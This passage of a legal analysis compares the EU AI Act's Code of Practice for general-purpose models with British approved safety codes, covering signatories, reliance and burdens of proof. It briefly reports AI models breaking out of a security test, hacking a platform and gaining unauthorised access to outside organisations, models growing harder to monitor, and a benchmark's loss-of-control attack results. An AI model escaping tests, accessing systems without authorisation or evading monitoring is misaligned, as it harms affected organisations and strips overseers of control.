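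A provider whose models do not pose systemic risk has no duties under Article 55, but the FAQ allows it to sign the Safety and Security chapter if it specifies which of its models the chapter will cover. Signing might suit a company that expects one of its models to cross the threshold soon, or one whose customers want some assurance about safety.

A signatory may withdraw at any time. The FAQ does not require notice or a reason, and it does not explain what happens next. Presumably the provider is immediately in the same position as a company that never signed, and has to explain how it now meets its duties. Withdrawal would not undo what it had already done or retract the documents it had sent. Withdrawing soon after an incident would also attract attention, so the right to withdraw is probably most useful to a company that objects to a revised text or has stopped offering models in the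 EU.

A British employer has no comparable right because employers don't sign up to approved codes. If an employer stops following an approved code, courts will still take the code into account.

### What a non-signatory should expect

A provider that does not sign the Code must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. According to the FAQ, it should report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares each measure with those in the Code. A provider that refuses to sign therefore still has to read the Code closely.

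The FAQ adds that such a provider may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, at any stage from development to withdrawal. The Commission explains that the AI Office will know less about how the company meets its duties and will need more detail, including about changes to models already on the market. This is reasonable, because an official has less to ask about a Model Report in a familiar form than about a company's own account of a method nobody else uses. But by the same reasoning, a non-signatory that volunteers equally full documents should not face many more requests than a signatory.

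Staffing also limits how much extra scrutiny the AI Office can apply. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff just before enforcement began. The Office also has an outside panel of 60 experts and a lead scientific adviser, but it still cannot test every model in depth. A large developer with very capable models can expect attention whether or not it signs. A small provider that does not sign is much more likely to receive a letter asking for more documents than a request to test its model.

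### Who signed and who refused

Twenty-six companies signed the whole Code in time for the first full list in August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and many much smaller firms. An early version of the European Commission's list shows 28 names, adding Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, and LINAGORA, a French software company.

By September 2026 the list had shrunk to 21. Eight small signatories, among them Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, were no longer listed, and AI Studio Delta had joined. The Commission's page does not explain the change. The eight may have withdrawn, or the AI Office may have concluded that they did not provide general-purpose models. None of the well-known developers had left, so the shorter list makes little difference to the Safety and Security chapter. The European Commission says in *The Commissions’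 enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that "most of the relevant providers" of the most advanced models have signed.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It announced that it "supports AI safety", as reported in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, and dismissed other parts of the Code as "overreach", according to TechInformed. The result is a little odd, because xAI accepted the chapter with the heaviest duties and turned down the two that apply to every provider. But it shows that a company can treat the chapters as separate offers. The Commission's list records that xAI must use alternative means for transparency and copyright.

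Meta refused to sign any of the Code's three chapters. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced the decision on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). He said the Code created "legal uncertainties" for developers and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also argued that such rules would "throttle" the development of the most advanced models in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them, as quoted in ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*. Kaplan pointed to a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses had asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock" on the AI Act.

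Kaplan did not say which measures he meant, but his complaint about scope has some basis. The Code covers risk culture and the division of responsibility among managers, which Article 55 does not mention. The usual reply is that a code exists to add detail, and that a company can hardly reduce serious risks if nobody is in charge of them. His point about uncertainty is a weaker reason for refusing to sign, because without the Code Meta still has to satisfy Article 55 and has less idea of what the Commission will accept. The economic argument is mostly an objection to the Act, which binds Meta whether or not it signs.

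In July 2026 Meta signed the separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, though PPC Land reports that the company warned against "additional regulatory complexity". Meta had still not signed the general-purpose Code when the Commission's list of signatories had 21 names.

No Chinese developer had signed by September 2026 either. TechInformed noted their absence from the first list of signatories, and the Commission has not explained why none have signed. Some Chinese companies may not consider themselves providers on the EU market. Others may prefer to show compliance by other means, or may be waiting to see how strictly the Commission enforces the Act.

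### The first requests for information

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information". He contrasts the requests with the "very cooperative" supervision of the previous year. They are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation.

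More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received an information request, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The Commission did not name them. Regnier said the requests had two strands, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and transparency. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

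Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the safety questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know:

- how developers protect their models and the buildings and equipment that house them, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
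- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

The Safety and Security chapter also covers all four subjects in some form, so a signatory that had kept its documents up to date should have had most of the answers ready. Other providers would have had to put them together from their own procedures.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the AI Office treated signatories and non-signatories differently, because the names of the firms it contacted are not public. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. Officials explained their selection by existing contact with providers rather than by who had signed the Code. Virkkunen said that the safety request did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue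 with some of them, and Regnier indicated that the letters went mainly to firms outside the AI Office's informal exchanges.

The selection could still have favoured signatories indirectly, since the AI Office had promised to work especially closely with them during the first year. If most of the companies in dialogue were signatories, then signatories would have received fewer letters even if nobody had used the signature as a criterion. The available facts fit that explanation, but they also fit the signature having played no part.

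Signing the Code would often not have prevented the Commission from writing to a provider about copyright or transparency. Virkkunen said that the Commission had written to developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The Code does not cover the training-data summary, so a provider that signed all three chapters and followed every measure could still have received a letter for not publishing one.

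Euractiv explains that a company that ignores a request will receive another and can then face a fine. Incomplete or misleading answers can also lead to fines. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, therefore recommends that providers decide in advance who will be responsible for a reply, who will review it and how they will check its accuracy. This advice is equally useful to signatories.

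### Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

Events in 2026 showed the limits of the promised trust. According to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), in July OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken out of a security test and hacked a platform for programmers, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had signed the whole Code. In September the Commission said it was in close contact with them but would not confirm that either had received a formal request.

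By mid-October the AI Office had sent requests to both companies. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Legal experts disagreed about whether the AI Act covered the incidents. In November the Commission asked for more information about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes the companies had since made to their safety practices, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

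On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the EU was preparing formal probes of both companies, which could open that month. This sequence matches the Commission's stated approach of talking to providers first and using its formal powers if that is not enough. Signing the Code may give a company longer talks with the Commission at the start, but after a serious incident it does not spare the company formal questions or, it seems, the prospect of an investigation.

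### Whether providers have a real choice

Soon after the Code came out, Barry Scannell and Leo Moore, lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry, questioned how voluntary it was. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports their argument that signatories that fell short would get help, while other developers would face closer scrutiny and immediate legal risk. The lawyers called this a two-tier system and thought parts of the Code had become something close to regulation.

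The Commission replies that companies remain free to choose another method, but that it needs some standard of comparison. When Meta refused to sign, a Commission spokesperson called the Code a "voluntary tool, but a solid benchmark" and warned that companies using alternative means risked more scrutiny, as quoted in The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct*. The FAQ presents that scrutiny as a result of knowing less about a company, rather than a penalty for refusing.

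The lawyers were right about the unequal treatment but overstated the immediate risk, because the Commission could not fine signatories or non-signatories for another year. The companies' behaviour also suggests that refusing was possible. Meta rejected the whole Code and xAI rejected two of its three chapters, yet the first two companies reported to be facing formal probes are both signatories. This does not prove equal treatment, since their models had caused unusually serious incidents, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Commission scrutinises only companies that refuse to sign.

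The objection is stronger when it concerns the content of the choice, because a provider can decline to sign the Code but cannot easily avoid being measured against it. Mätzler describes the alternative to signing as complying with the Code's "three chapters another way", although the law requires compliance with Articles 53 and 55, not with the chapters. If officials think the same way, a non-signatory will have to justify every departure from a text it rejected. Whether that would amount to a binding rule depends on how the Commission treats good alternatives in practice.

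The choice also depends on a company's resources. Meta can pay lawyers and safety researchers to design a different method of compliance and defend it for years. A provider with a turnover of €200 million could be fined 7.5% of that turnover and may have only a few people working on compliance. The Code gives such a company a method that the Commission has already assessed as adequate, so designing another would make sense only if a particular measure were unworkable for its models.

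## Relying on a code to show that the duty has been met

Neither system guarantees a company protection from prosecution or fines, even if it has done everything in a code. The British regulator clearly states that an employer that follows a code has done enough on the matters the code covers. In the EU, an AI provider has a right to use the Code as evidence, but the Commission decides how much weight to give it.

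### What HSE promises to firms that follow an approved code

HSE tells firms that if they follow the advice in an approved code they "will be doing enough to comply with the law". It says only that firms following its ordinary guidance will "normally" be doing enough. HSE prints these statements in the publications themselves, so a safety manager can point to the relevant page when a director asks whether the company needs to spend more.

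However, this promise comes from the regulator, and Parliament did not enact it. Section 17 of the 1974 Act, which gives approved codes their special status in criminal trials, deals only with defendants who failed to observe a code, so it gives no immunity to those who observed one. In principle, a court could convict an employer who had followed a code in full, because the offence is failing to do what was reasonably practicable.

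An employer who followed the code is unlikely to be convicted where the code deals directly with the danger. HSE has little reason to bring a prosecution that contradicts its own publication. If it did, the code would be strong evidence for the employer, who has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. HSE's statement does not bind the public prosecutor in Scotland.

The employer might also ask the judge to stop the trial as an abuse of process, but this would be difficult. In *R v Abu Hamza* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that such an argument will rarely succeed unless the investigators or prosecutors told the defendant unequivocally that they would not prosecute, and the defendant relied on that to his detriment. HSE's statement describes what the law requires of everybody and is not a promise not to prosecute a particular firm.

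More seriously, HSE's promise covers only the "specific matters" on which the code gives advice. Suppose the warehouse code on forklift trucks and pedestrians covers barriers, walkways, speed and training, but not exhaust fumes. A company follows the whole code, but in winter its staff keep the loading doors shut, carbon monoxide from the gas-powered trucks builds up, and a packer collapses. HSE's promise would not cover how the company dealt with the fumes.

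The code does not help the company here, because section 2 of the 1974 Act still required it to protect the packer from the fumes. The company would have to show that better ventilation, gas alarms or electric trucks were not reasonably practicable, and a few alarms cost very little. If a truck had hit the packer instead, the company could have relied on the code with some confidence. A firm should therefore list its hazards before opening the code, then check which ones the code covers.

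### What Article 55(2) allows

The EU rule on reliance is in Article 55(2) of the AI Act, which consists of three sentences. myctrl.tools' *Article 55.2* reproduces them in full. Under the first, providers of models with systemic risk "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance. Each part of that sentence affects how much protection the Code gives:

- **"May rely"** gives the provider a right. The Commission cannot refuse to look at the Code or insist on some other method of proof.
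- **"To demonstrate compliance"** makes the Code a means of proof. The provider still has to comply with the duties themselves, and the Commission can find the demonstration unconvincing.
- **"The obligations set out in paragraph 1"** are the four systemic-risk duties. The Safety and Security chapter is no defence to a complaint about copyright or data protection.
- **"Until a harmonised standard is published"** makes the right temporary.

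The second sentence concerns harmonised standards, technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Complying with one gives a provider a "presumption of conformity" with the duties that the standard covers. The preceding sentence, on codes, does not use that phrase, so it is hard to argue that codes have the same effect.

The third sentence applies to providers who do not follow an approved code "or do not comply with" a harmonised standard. They must demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance "for assessment by the Commission". Read literally, the "or" would cover even a provider that followed the Code perfectly, because there is no harmonised standard to comply with. The sentence makes sense only if it means providers who do neither. It also depends on adhering to a code, so a company that signs the Code but does not follow it gains nothing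 from signing.

The third sentence mentions assessment by the Commission only for alternative means, but a signatory cannot use this to argue that the Commission may not question its compliance. The Code's statement of objectives, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, and every signatory accepted that statement by signing the Code.

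### How a harmonised standard would differ

The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models describe a code as a temporary tool for demonstrating compliance. They add that a harmonised standard, "as opposed to" a code, gives a presumption of conformity. Recital 41 of the July 2026 amendment confirms that codes do not give this presumption.

A presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof. The European Commission explains in its FAQ on AI standards that public authorities then have to disprove conformity. The duty itself remains, as *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) points out, so an authority with good enough evidence can still show that a firm that followed the standard broke the law.

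The Commission already has to prove an infringement before it can fine an AI provider, but a presumption of conformity changes what it has to prove. Suppose that a thief copies a model and the Commission argues that the security was inadequate. If the provider had followed the Code, the Commission would weigh that fact together with the theft, expert opinion and what other companies do. If the provider had followed a harmonised standard on model security, the Commission would have to start from the position that the security was adequate and explain why the standard had not been enough in this case. A presumption also helps before any dispute begins, because a provider can answer an official's question by showing that it meets the standard.

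No such standard exists for the systemic-risk duties. Article 40(2) of the Act provides for standards on both general-purpose models and high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). But the Commission's FAQ lists requests for standards on ten subjects, from risk management to cybersecurity, and all of them concern high-risk systems. *Boiling the Frog*, which presents a safety test for AI agents, noted in May 2026 that the Commission had not requested any standards for the duties the Code covers. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 requires the Commission to make a new request, but only for high-risk systems.

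Even after a request for harmonised standards, providers would wait years for them. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up their joint AI committee in June 2021 and expected to publish the first harmonised standards for the Act only in 2026. The Commission then reviews each standard before citing it in the EU's Official Journal.

A provider's right to rely on the Code ends when a standard "is published", but recital 117 of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, makes the presumption of conformity depend on the AI Office also assessing the standard as suitable. If "published" meant publication by CEN and CENELEC, a provider could lose the right to rely on the Code before it gained the presumption. The better reading is that "published" means cited in the Official Journal, since citation follows the Commission's review. A second problem is harder to solve, because on a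 literal reading a standard on security alone would end reliance on the Code for all four duties. The legislature can hardly have intended that, and the sensible solution is to let providers keep relying on the Code for whatever the standard leaves out.

### A common mistake about the Code

Following the Code does not give a provider the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would, though scholars often say it does. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) claims that providers who sign and follow the Code "benefit from a presumption of conformity", and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the same claim about compliance with the Code. Both are wrong, and were before the July 2026 amendment too, because it did not change the wording of Article 55(2). *Boiling the Frog* gets the point right. The Commission's FAQ describes the presumption as "unique to harmonised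 standards". That is true as between standards and codes, but the Act also attaches a presumption to "common specifications", which the Commission can adopt itself if a standard it has requested does not arrive or is not good enough.

A provider that wrongly believes it has a presumption of compliance may keep sparse records, expecting that the Commission would have to prove a breach. It could then lack the records it needs to demonstrate compliance under the Code.

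### What a signatory can show, and how it can fall short

A signatory's evidence is mainly its Framework, Model Reports, incident reports and supporting records. It can send these to the AI Office without giving up its trade secrets, because *Article 55* requires them to be treated confidentially. For each of the four duties, the signatory could have the right documents and still fail to show that it has met the duty.

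| Duty | What the signatory can show | How it could still fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | Test results, sample inputs and outputs, any reports by outside evaluators | The tests failed to bring out a dangerous ability that users soon found |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Risk tiers, analysis of each risk, reasons for accepting what remains | The provider overlooked a risk or badly underestimated it |
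| Report serious incidents | Dated reports and an incident log | It knew of a death on the first day and waited until the tenth, the Code's limit, although the Act requires a report "without undue delay" |
| Secure the model | A description of the safeguards and the results of attempts to break them | A state-backed group with far more than €1 million stole the model |

The second row is likely to cause the most trouble. Suppose a provider completes every heading of a Model Report. It tests whether its model can carry out a large cyberattack, finds that the model fails at several steps, and releases it. Two months later, outsiders discover that twenty copies of the model working together can complete the attack.

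Whether the provider can rely on the Code depends on why it missed this. If it tested only a single copy to save time, it probably did not follow the Code. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that signatories must test what a model can do in practice, including as part of a larger system, and that the Code lists collusion with other AI systems among the sources of risk. The report would be formally complete, but the Commission could treat the missing test as a failure to adhere to the Code.

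Suppose instead that the provider tested groups of copies by the best methods then available, and the ability appeared only because someone later invented a better way to coordinate them. The provider has then followed the Code and probably complied with Article 55, because the duty is to assess and mitigate risks, and a careful assessment can turn out to be wrong. The provider would still have to update its report and safeguards once it learned of the discovery.

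In the difficult case between these two, the provider ran some group tests that its specialists thought sufficient, but two competitors were already running much harder ones. The Code's measures leave so much to judgement that both sides could cite them. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises the Code for giving too little practical guidance on turning its requirements into effective risk management. A provider's compliance with the Code can therefore itself be disputed, unlike compliance with a British code that specifies the height of a barrier.

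A provider can also miss a whole category of risk, as the warehouse did with its fumes. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess, and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* observes that these hardly touch on fundamental rights. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes those rights, so the Code requires signatories to look beyond the four, but it gives them much less help when they do. A provider that had concentrated on weapons and cyberattacks could easily overlook its model's tendency to rank older job applicants lower, which might be a systemic risk if many employers used the model.

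Outside tests will supply some of the evidence against providers. *Boiling the Frog* reports that attacks succeeded 94.0% of the time in its loss-of-control scenarios and calls this a "measured deficit" against the Code. That claim is too strong, because the Code sets no maximum success rate for attacks, and a provider might show that the test scenarios were unrealistic or that its other safeguards would have prevented any harm. But a provider whose Model Report describes loss of control as a negligible risk would need to explain such a result convincingly.

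### Resisting a fine after following the Code

If the Commission fined a provider that had kept to the Code, the provider would naturally reply that the Commission had itself judged the Code adequate. Its complaint would be stronger because the Commission, in its July 2025 press release, promised signatories "increased legal certainty" compared with providers that prove compliance in other ways. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* says that the Code "does not provide legal certainty", because it is voluntary and not conclusive. Both statements can be true, since a signatory knows more than a non-signatory about what the Commission expects but cannot be certain that it has done enough.

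EU law protects legitimate expectations, so an authority may not go back on assurances that someone has reasonably relied on. The EU courts apply this strictly and look for precise, unconditional and consistent assurances from an authority with the power to give them. In *Schenker* (2013), Austrian freight companies had fixed prices under an agreement that their lawyers considered lawful and an Austrian court had approved as a minor cartel. The Court of Justice held that neither legal advice nor a national authority's decision could save a company from a fine for breaking EU competition law.

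A signatory is in a better position than the freight companies, because the Commission both assessed the Code and enforces the Act. But the Commission assessed only the text, not how any particular company would apply it, and the Code includes a warning that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. For an open-ended measure, such as one requiring "appropriate" evaluations, a provider would struggle to identify any precise assurance that its own evaluations were good enough.

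The argument is much stronger where the Code is exact. Suppose a provider could show that it had met the Code's security goal, which covers attackers with €1 million to spend, and the Commission fined it for not preparing for attackers with €5 million. The provider could point to a specific figure in a text that the Commission had found to cover the duty. The Commission would do better to change its assessment, or have the Code revised, and apply the higher standard from then on.

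*Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about a cartel in heating pipes, also gives the provider some help. The Court of Justice held that when the Commission publishes rules on how it will use its discretion, it limits that discretion and may breach legitimate expectations or equal treatment if it departs from them. The Commission's published promise to focus on monitoring adherence to the Code is such a rule, so a provider that adheres to the Code could object if the Commission ignored this altogether. But the Commission has not promised that adherence will end the inquiry.

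A provider could also appeal to legal certainty, the principle that people must be able to know what the law requires of them, and argue that "adequate" is too vague a basis for a fine unless the Commission accepts the Code as its meaning. But the Court accepted in the same pipe case that a rule can be clear enough even if companies need legal advice to apply it. The Court also expects professional businesses to take special care, and large AI developers can afford legal advice.

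A provider's best defence is probably in Article 101(1) of the AI Act, which lets the Commission fine a provider only for an infringement committed "intentionally or negligently". A provider that carefully followed a method the Commission had publicly assessed as adequate has a good case that it was not negligent, even if the result fell short of Article 55. It would not need to prove that anyone had made it a promise. If this defence failed, it could still ask for a lower fine because of its commitments under the Code.

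This defence protects only against fines. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk, or to withdraw a model from the market, without showing that anyone was at fault, and for some companies a withdrawal would cost more than the fine. A provider that wants firmer protection can seek it through its dialogue with the AI Office. The Commission describes these technical talks as its "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance. A letter from the AI Office accepting a particular test method, after full disclosure, would come much closer to a precise assurance than the adequacy assessment. The EU courts have not yet decided a case on the Code, so a provider cannot know how much weight they would give to such a letter or to the assessment.

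### Which instrument protects a firm best

A firm gets the most legal protection from faithfully following a harmonised standard, less from a British approved code, less again from the EU Code, and the least from ordinary HSE guidance.

A harmonised standard gives a firm the strongest protection because the legislature itself attached a presumption of conformity to it. The firm does not depend on the regulator's goodwill, and an authority that disagrees must overcome the presumption with evidence. An annex to the standard matches its clauses to the legal requirements, so the firm can see which requirements are covered. Providers of systemic-risk models cannot yet use this route because no such standard exists for them.

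An approved code is more useful to an employer than the EU Code is to a provider, even though Article 55(2) gives providers a statutory right to rely on the Code and the 1974 Act gives employers no corresponding right. The employer has an unqualified statement from the usual prosecutor that following the advice is enough. The advice is also usually concrete, so the employer can prove that it was followed. A provider has to defend its own judgements under a Code that expressly leaves the question of compliance open.

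In law, the EU Code ranks slightly above HSE guidance because the AI Act names codes of practice as a means of demonstrating compliance and requires the Commission to take a provider's commitments into account when it sets a fine. HSE guidance has no comparable status. An employer can show it to a court, but the court decides how much weight to give it. In daily practice, however, HSE guidance may well offer more protection. A hotel that keeps its hot water at the temperatures in HSE's technical guidance probably has less to fear from its regulator than an AI company that has followed every measure of the Code for a new model, because engineers have understood the hotel's hazard for decades.

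## What must be proved when a code was not followed

Departing from a code is not in itself unlawful in Britain or the EU. The regulator has to show that the company broke the duty behind the code, which is much easier under British law. Once the prosecution proves that a company did not follow a relevant part of an approved code, the court can treat part of the offence as proved unless the company shows that it met its duty in another way. The Commission can use a departure from the EU Code as evidence and demand an explanation, but on the better reading of the AI Act, it must still prove the breach before it can impose a fine.

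### Section 17 step by step

Section 17 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* first provides that a failure to observe an approved code does not "of itself" make anyone liable in criminal or civil proceedings. If an inspector finds that a warehouse has no marked walkways, although an approved code on forklift trucks recommends them, HSE cannot charge the company with breaking the code. It has to charge an offence under the 1974 Act or its regulations, such as failing to ensure the safety of employees under section 2. An injured packer who sued would have to prove negligence or some other civil wrong, because breach of the code is not enough.

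The rest of the section applies only to criminal trials. It makes any provision of an approved code admissible if the court considers it relevant to the legal requirement at issue. The prosecutor can therefore show the jury the page on walkways as an official account of good practice.

If the prosecution proves that the company failed to observe a code provision relevant to something the prosecution has to establish, the court takes that point as proved unless it is satisfied that the company complied on that point in some other way.

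The regulations on hazardous substances require the hotel with old pipework to make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk from legionella. Without an approved code, the prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the hotel's assessment was not good enough, and the two sides' experts might well disagree. L8 calls for an assessment of the water systems on the premises, so the prosecution can instead prove something simpler, such as that the assessment left out the showers. The court then takes it as proved that the assessment was unsuitable, unless the hotel can point to other evidence, such as a contractor's separate report on the showers.

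HSE's *Proving the offence*, part of its guide to enforcement, treats failure to follow a code as proof that the accused contravened the legal requirement, unless the accused can show suitable alternative measures. Section 17 is narrower, because it covers only the "matter" to which the code's provision relates. The prosecution must still prove everything else, including that the accused was the employer, and it must prove the departure from the code to the criminal standard. The difference hardly matters in the hotel's case, because only the assessment is disputed. It could decide a case in which the code dealt with only one of three disputed points.

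Section 17 does not specify who must satisfy the court that the company complied in another way, or to what standard of proof. HSE treats this as the defendant's task, and a defendant who has to prove something must do so on the balance of probabilities. The prosecution's evidence could also help the company. If the prosecution's expert conceded that the contractor's report was thorough, the court could be satisfied without hearing any defence witnesses.

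### How section 17 and section 40 fit together

Unlike the duty to assess legionella, sections 2 and 3 of the 1974 Act require only what is reasonably practicable. Section 17 helps the prosecution with the points it has to prove, but under section 40 the accused must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

In *R v Chargot* (2008) the House of Lords, then the highest British court, held that the prosecution only has to prove that the employer did not achieve the result the Act requires. For section 2 that result is the safety of employees, so proving a real risk to them is enough. According to LCCSA's *R v Chargot Ltd (t/a Contract Services) & Ors* (2008), a case summary from an association of London criminal solicitors, prosecutors must do more than assert that a risk existed, but they need not identify and prove specific breaches of duty as long as the defendant has fair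 notice of the case.

Section 17 therefore adds little after a serious accident. *The Reverse Burden of Proof in Health and Safety Prosecutions* (Green and Moody, 2021) explains that the House of Lords treated an injury as itself showing that the employer had failed to ensure safety. When there has been no accident, the prosecution has to establish the risk by other means, so section 17 is more useful. If the warehouse ignored the approved code's advice on walkways, the court may take it as proved that the trucks put staff at risk.

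The approved code also matters under section 40. Section 17 does not formally apply to what was reasonably practicable, because the prosecution does not have to prove that point, but the jury has already seen the code. The company will struggle to convince the jury that marked walkways were grossly disproportionate to the risk when HSE recommended them after consultation and with a minister's consent.

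A company can argue under section 17 that it did enough in a different way, and under section 40 that doing more would have been unreasonable. The same facts often support both arguments. Proximity alarms on every truck might show that the warehouse controlled the risk without walkways, and also that walkways would have added too little safety to justify their cost.

HSE nevertheless advises its prosecutors not to leave reasonable practicability to the defence. During their own case, they should present evidence of what the company could have done, known as "advance rebuttal", because they may lose the opportunity once that case closes. This evidence also affects the sentence, since the court may consider how far the company fell short of what was reasonably practicable. In a typical trial both sides offer evidence on every important point, so the burden of proof matters most when the jury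 has heard all of it and still cannot decide.

### Why the courts accept the reverse burden

Under section 40, a jury can convict an employer even if jurors have a reasonable doubt about whether the employer could have done more, because the employer bears a legal burden and must prove that it could not have. An evidential burden is lighter. A defendant who claims self-defence, for example, only has to produce enough evidence to raise the possibility, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

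In May 2002, a Crown Court judge ruled that section 40 imposed only an evidential burden, according to CMS's *Health and safety prosecutions*. He was following *R v Lambert* (2001), a drugs case in which the House of Lords had found that a legal burden on the defendant undermined the presumption of innocence, which the European Convention on Human Rights protects.

The Court of Appeal took the opposite view of section 40 in *R v Davies* seven months later. Mr Davies ran a plant hire firm, and a reversing JCB digger had crushed one of his self-employed subcontractors to death. The court accepted that section 40 made "some inroad into the presumption of innocence", so the state had to justify it. The Court of Appeal's *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v* (2021), a later decision on the same question, summarises why the judges in *Davies* thought a legal burden was justified:

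- People who run a business have chosen a regulated activity, usually for gain, and have accepted the controls that come with it.
- The prosecution still has to prove that the defendant owed the duty and fell below the safety standard, for instance by exposing someone to risk.
- The defendant knows what precautions it took and why, so these facts should not be hard for it to prove.
- If the prosecution had to disprove the defence, the trial would turn on what the regulator thought the defendant should have done. In the most complicated cases, only the defendant might have the necessary expertise.
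- The defendant did not face prison.

The House of Lords approved *Davies* in *Chargot*. *Don't mention rights (2008)*, a post on a New Zealand criminal law blog, quotes at length from Lord Hope's opinion, which compared two earlier cases. In *Lambert*, the defendant might have had no idea what he was carrying. But in a case about counterfeit goods, the House had accepted a legal burden because traders can be expected to take some care over where their stock comes from. Lord Hope thought employers were more like the traders, since they can be expected to accept the general principles of safety law and to have the means to apply them.

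The point about prison has not held since 2009. Lord Hope knew of the new penalties and did not think they made the burden disproportionate. Green and Moody report that about 8% of convictions of individuals in 2019/20 led to immediate custody.

In *AH Ltd*, a care-home company and its director tried to reopen the question of who must prove reasonable practicability. A resident had died after scalding water entered her bath, and the prosecution said that a suitable, well-maintained mixing valve would have prevented it. The defendants argued that reasonable practicability is part of the offence, so the prosecution should have to prove it like any other part. They added that HSE has ample powers to investigate and that both sides now call experts on the issue in almost every case. They also pointed out that prosecutors bear the full burden of proof in dangerous driving cases, even though road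 accidents injured more than 160,000 people in 2018.

The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal in March 2021. It considered itself bound by the House of Lords' approval of *Davies* and dealt with the matter in three paragraphs, so it did not answer each argument. The comparison with driving has some force, because drivers also choose a regulated activity. But driving usually takes place in public, whereas an employer may be the only one who knows what a different precaution would have cost. Realistically, only Parliament or the Supreme Court, which took over the House of Lords' judicial role, could now change the rule.

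All three appeals concerned section 40, and none decided whether the separate reversal in section 17 is compatible with the presumption of innocence. It probably is, because the prosecution must first prove a departure from a published text, and the company is well placed to show what it did instead. A defendant would still have an argument that was unavailable in *AH Ltd*. The judges in *Davies* were reassured that the prosecution had to prove a breach of the safety standard, and section 17 can also relieve the prosecution of part of that task.

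An approved code can determine the outcome of a criminal case without appearing in the law reports, because juries do not give reasons and many defendants plead guilty. Approved codes have also influenced civil cases, where the special rule in section 17 does not apply. In *Ellis v Bristol City Council* (2007), a care worker had slipped on urine in a care-home corridor. The Court of Appeal used the approved code on workplaces to help interpret the regulation on floors.

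### Ireland's milder rule

Ireland has a similar system of safety duties and codes, but its Safety, Health and Welfare at Work Act 2005 gives codes less force at trial. Better Regulation's *Use of codes of practice in criminal proceedings* reproduces section 61, which makes a code admissible if it appears to give practical guidance on the requirement in question. The prosecution can put a defendant's failure to observe the code in evidence, but section 61 does not require the court to treat anything as proved as a result.

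Section 61 also makes compliance with a code admissible, on the same terms as failure to observe it. Section 17 of the British Act does not mention compliance, although a British company can present it as ordinary evidence.

Under section 81 of the 2005 Act, Ireland's equivalent of section 40, an Irish employer must still prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. If an Irish warehouse company ignored a code's advice on walkways, the prosecution would have to persuade the court that staff were at risk, using the code as one piece of evidence. The company would then have to justify not doing more. Section 61's treatment of codes is close to the EU's, where a departure from a code is also evidence and no rule makes it proof.

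### What the Commission can do to a provider

If informal talks are not enough, the Commission has four formal powers over providers of general-purpose models:

- **Requesting information.** Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, it can ask for the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It must state its legal basis and purpose, and set a deadline.
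- **Evaluating the model.** The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to test a model if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It must consult the AI Board first, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work.
- **Requiring measures.** Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can request safeguards against a systemic risk, or have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
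- **Imposing fines.** The European Commission's *Article 101* covers breaches of the Act and failures to cooperate with the other three powers.

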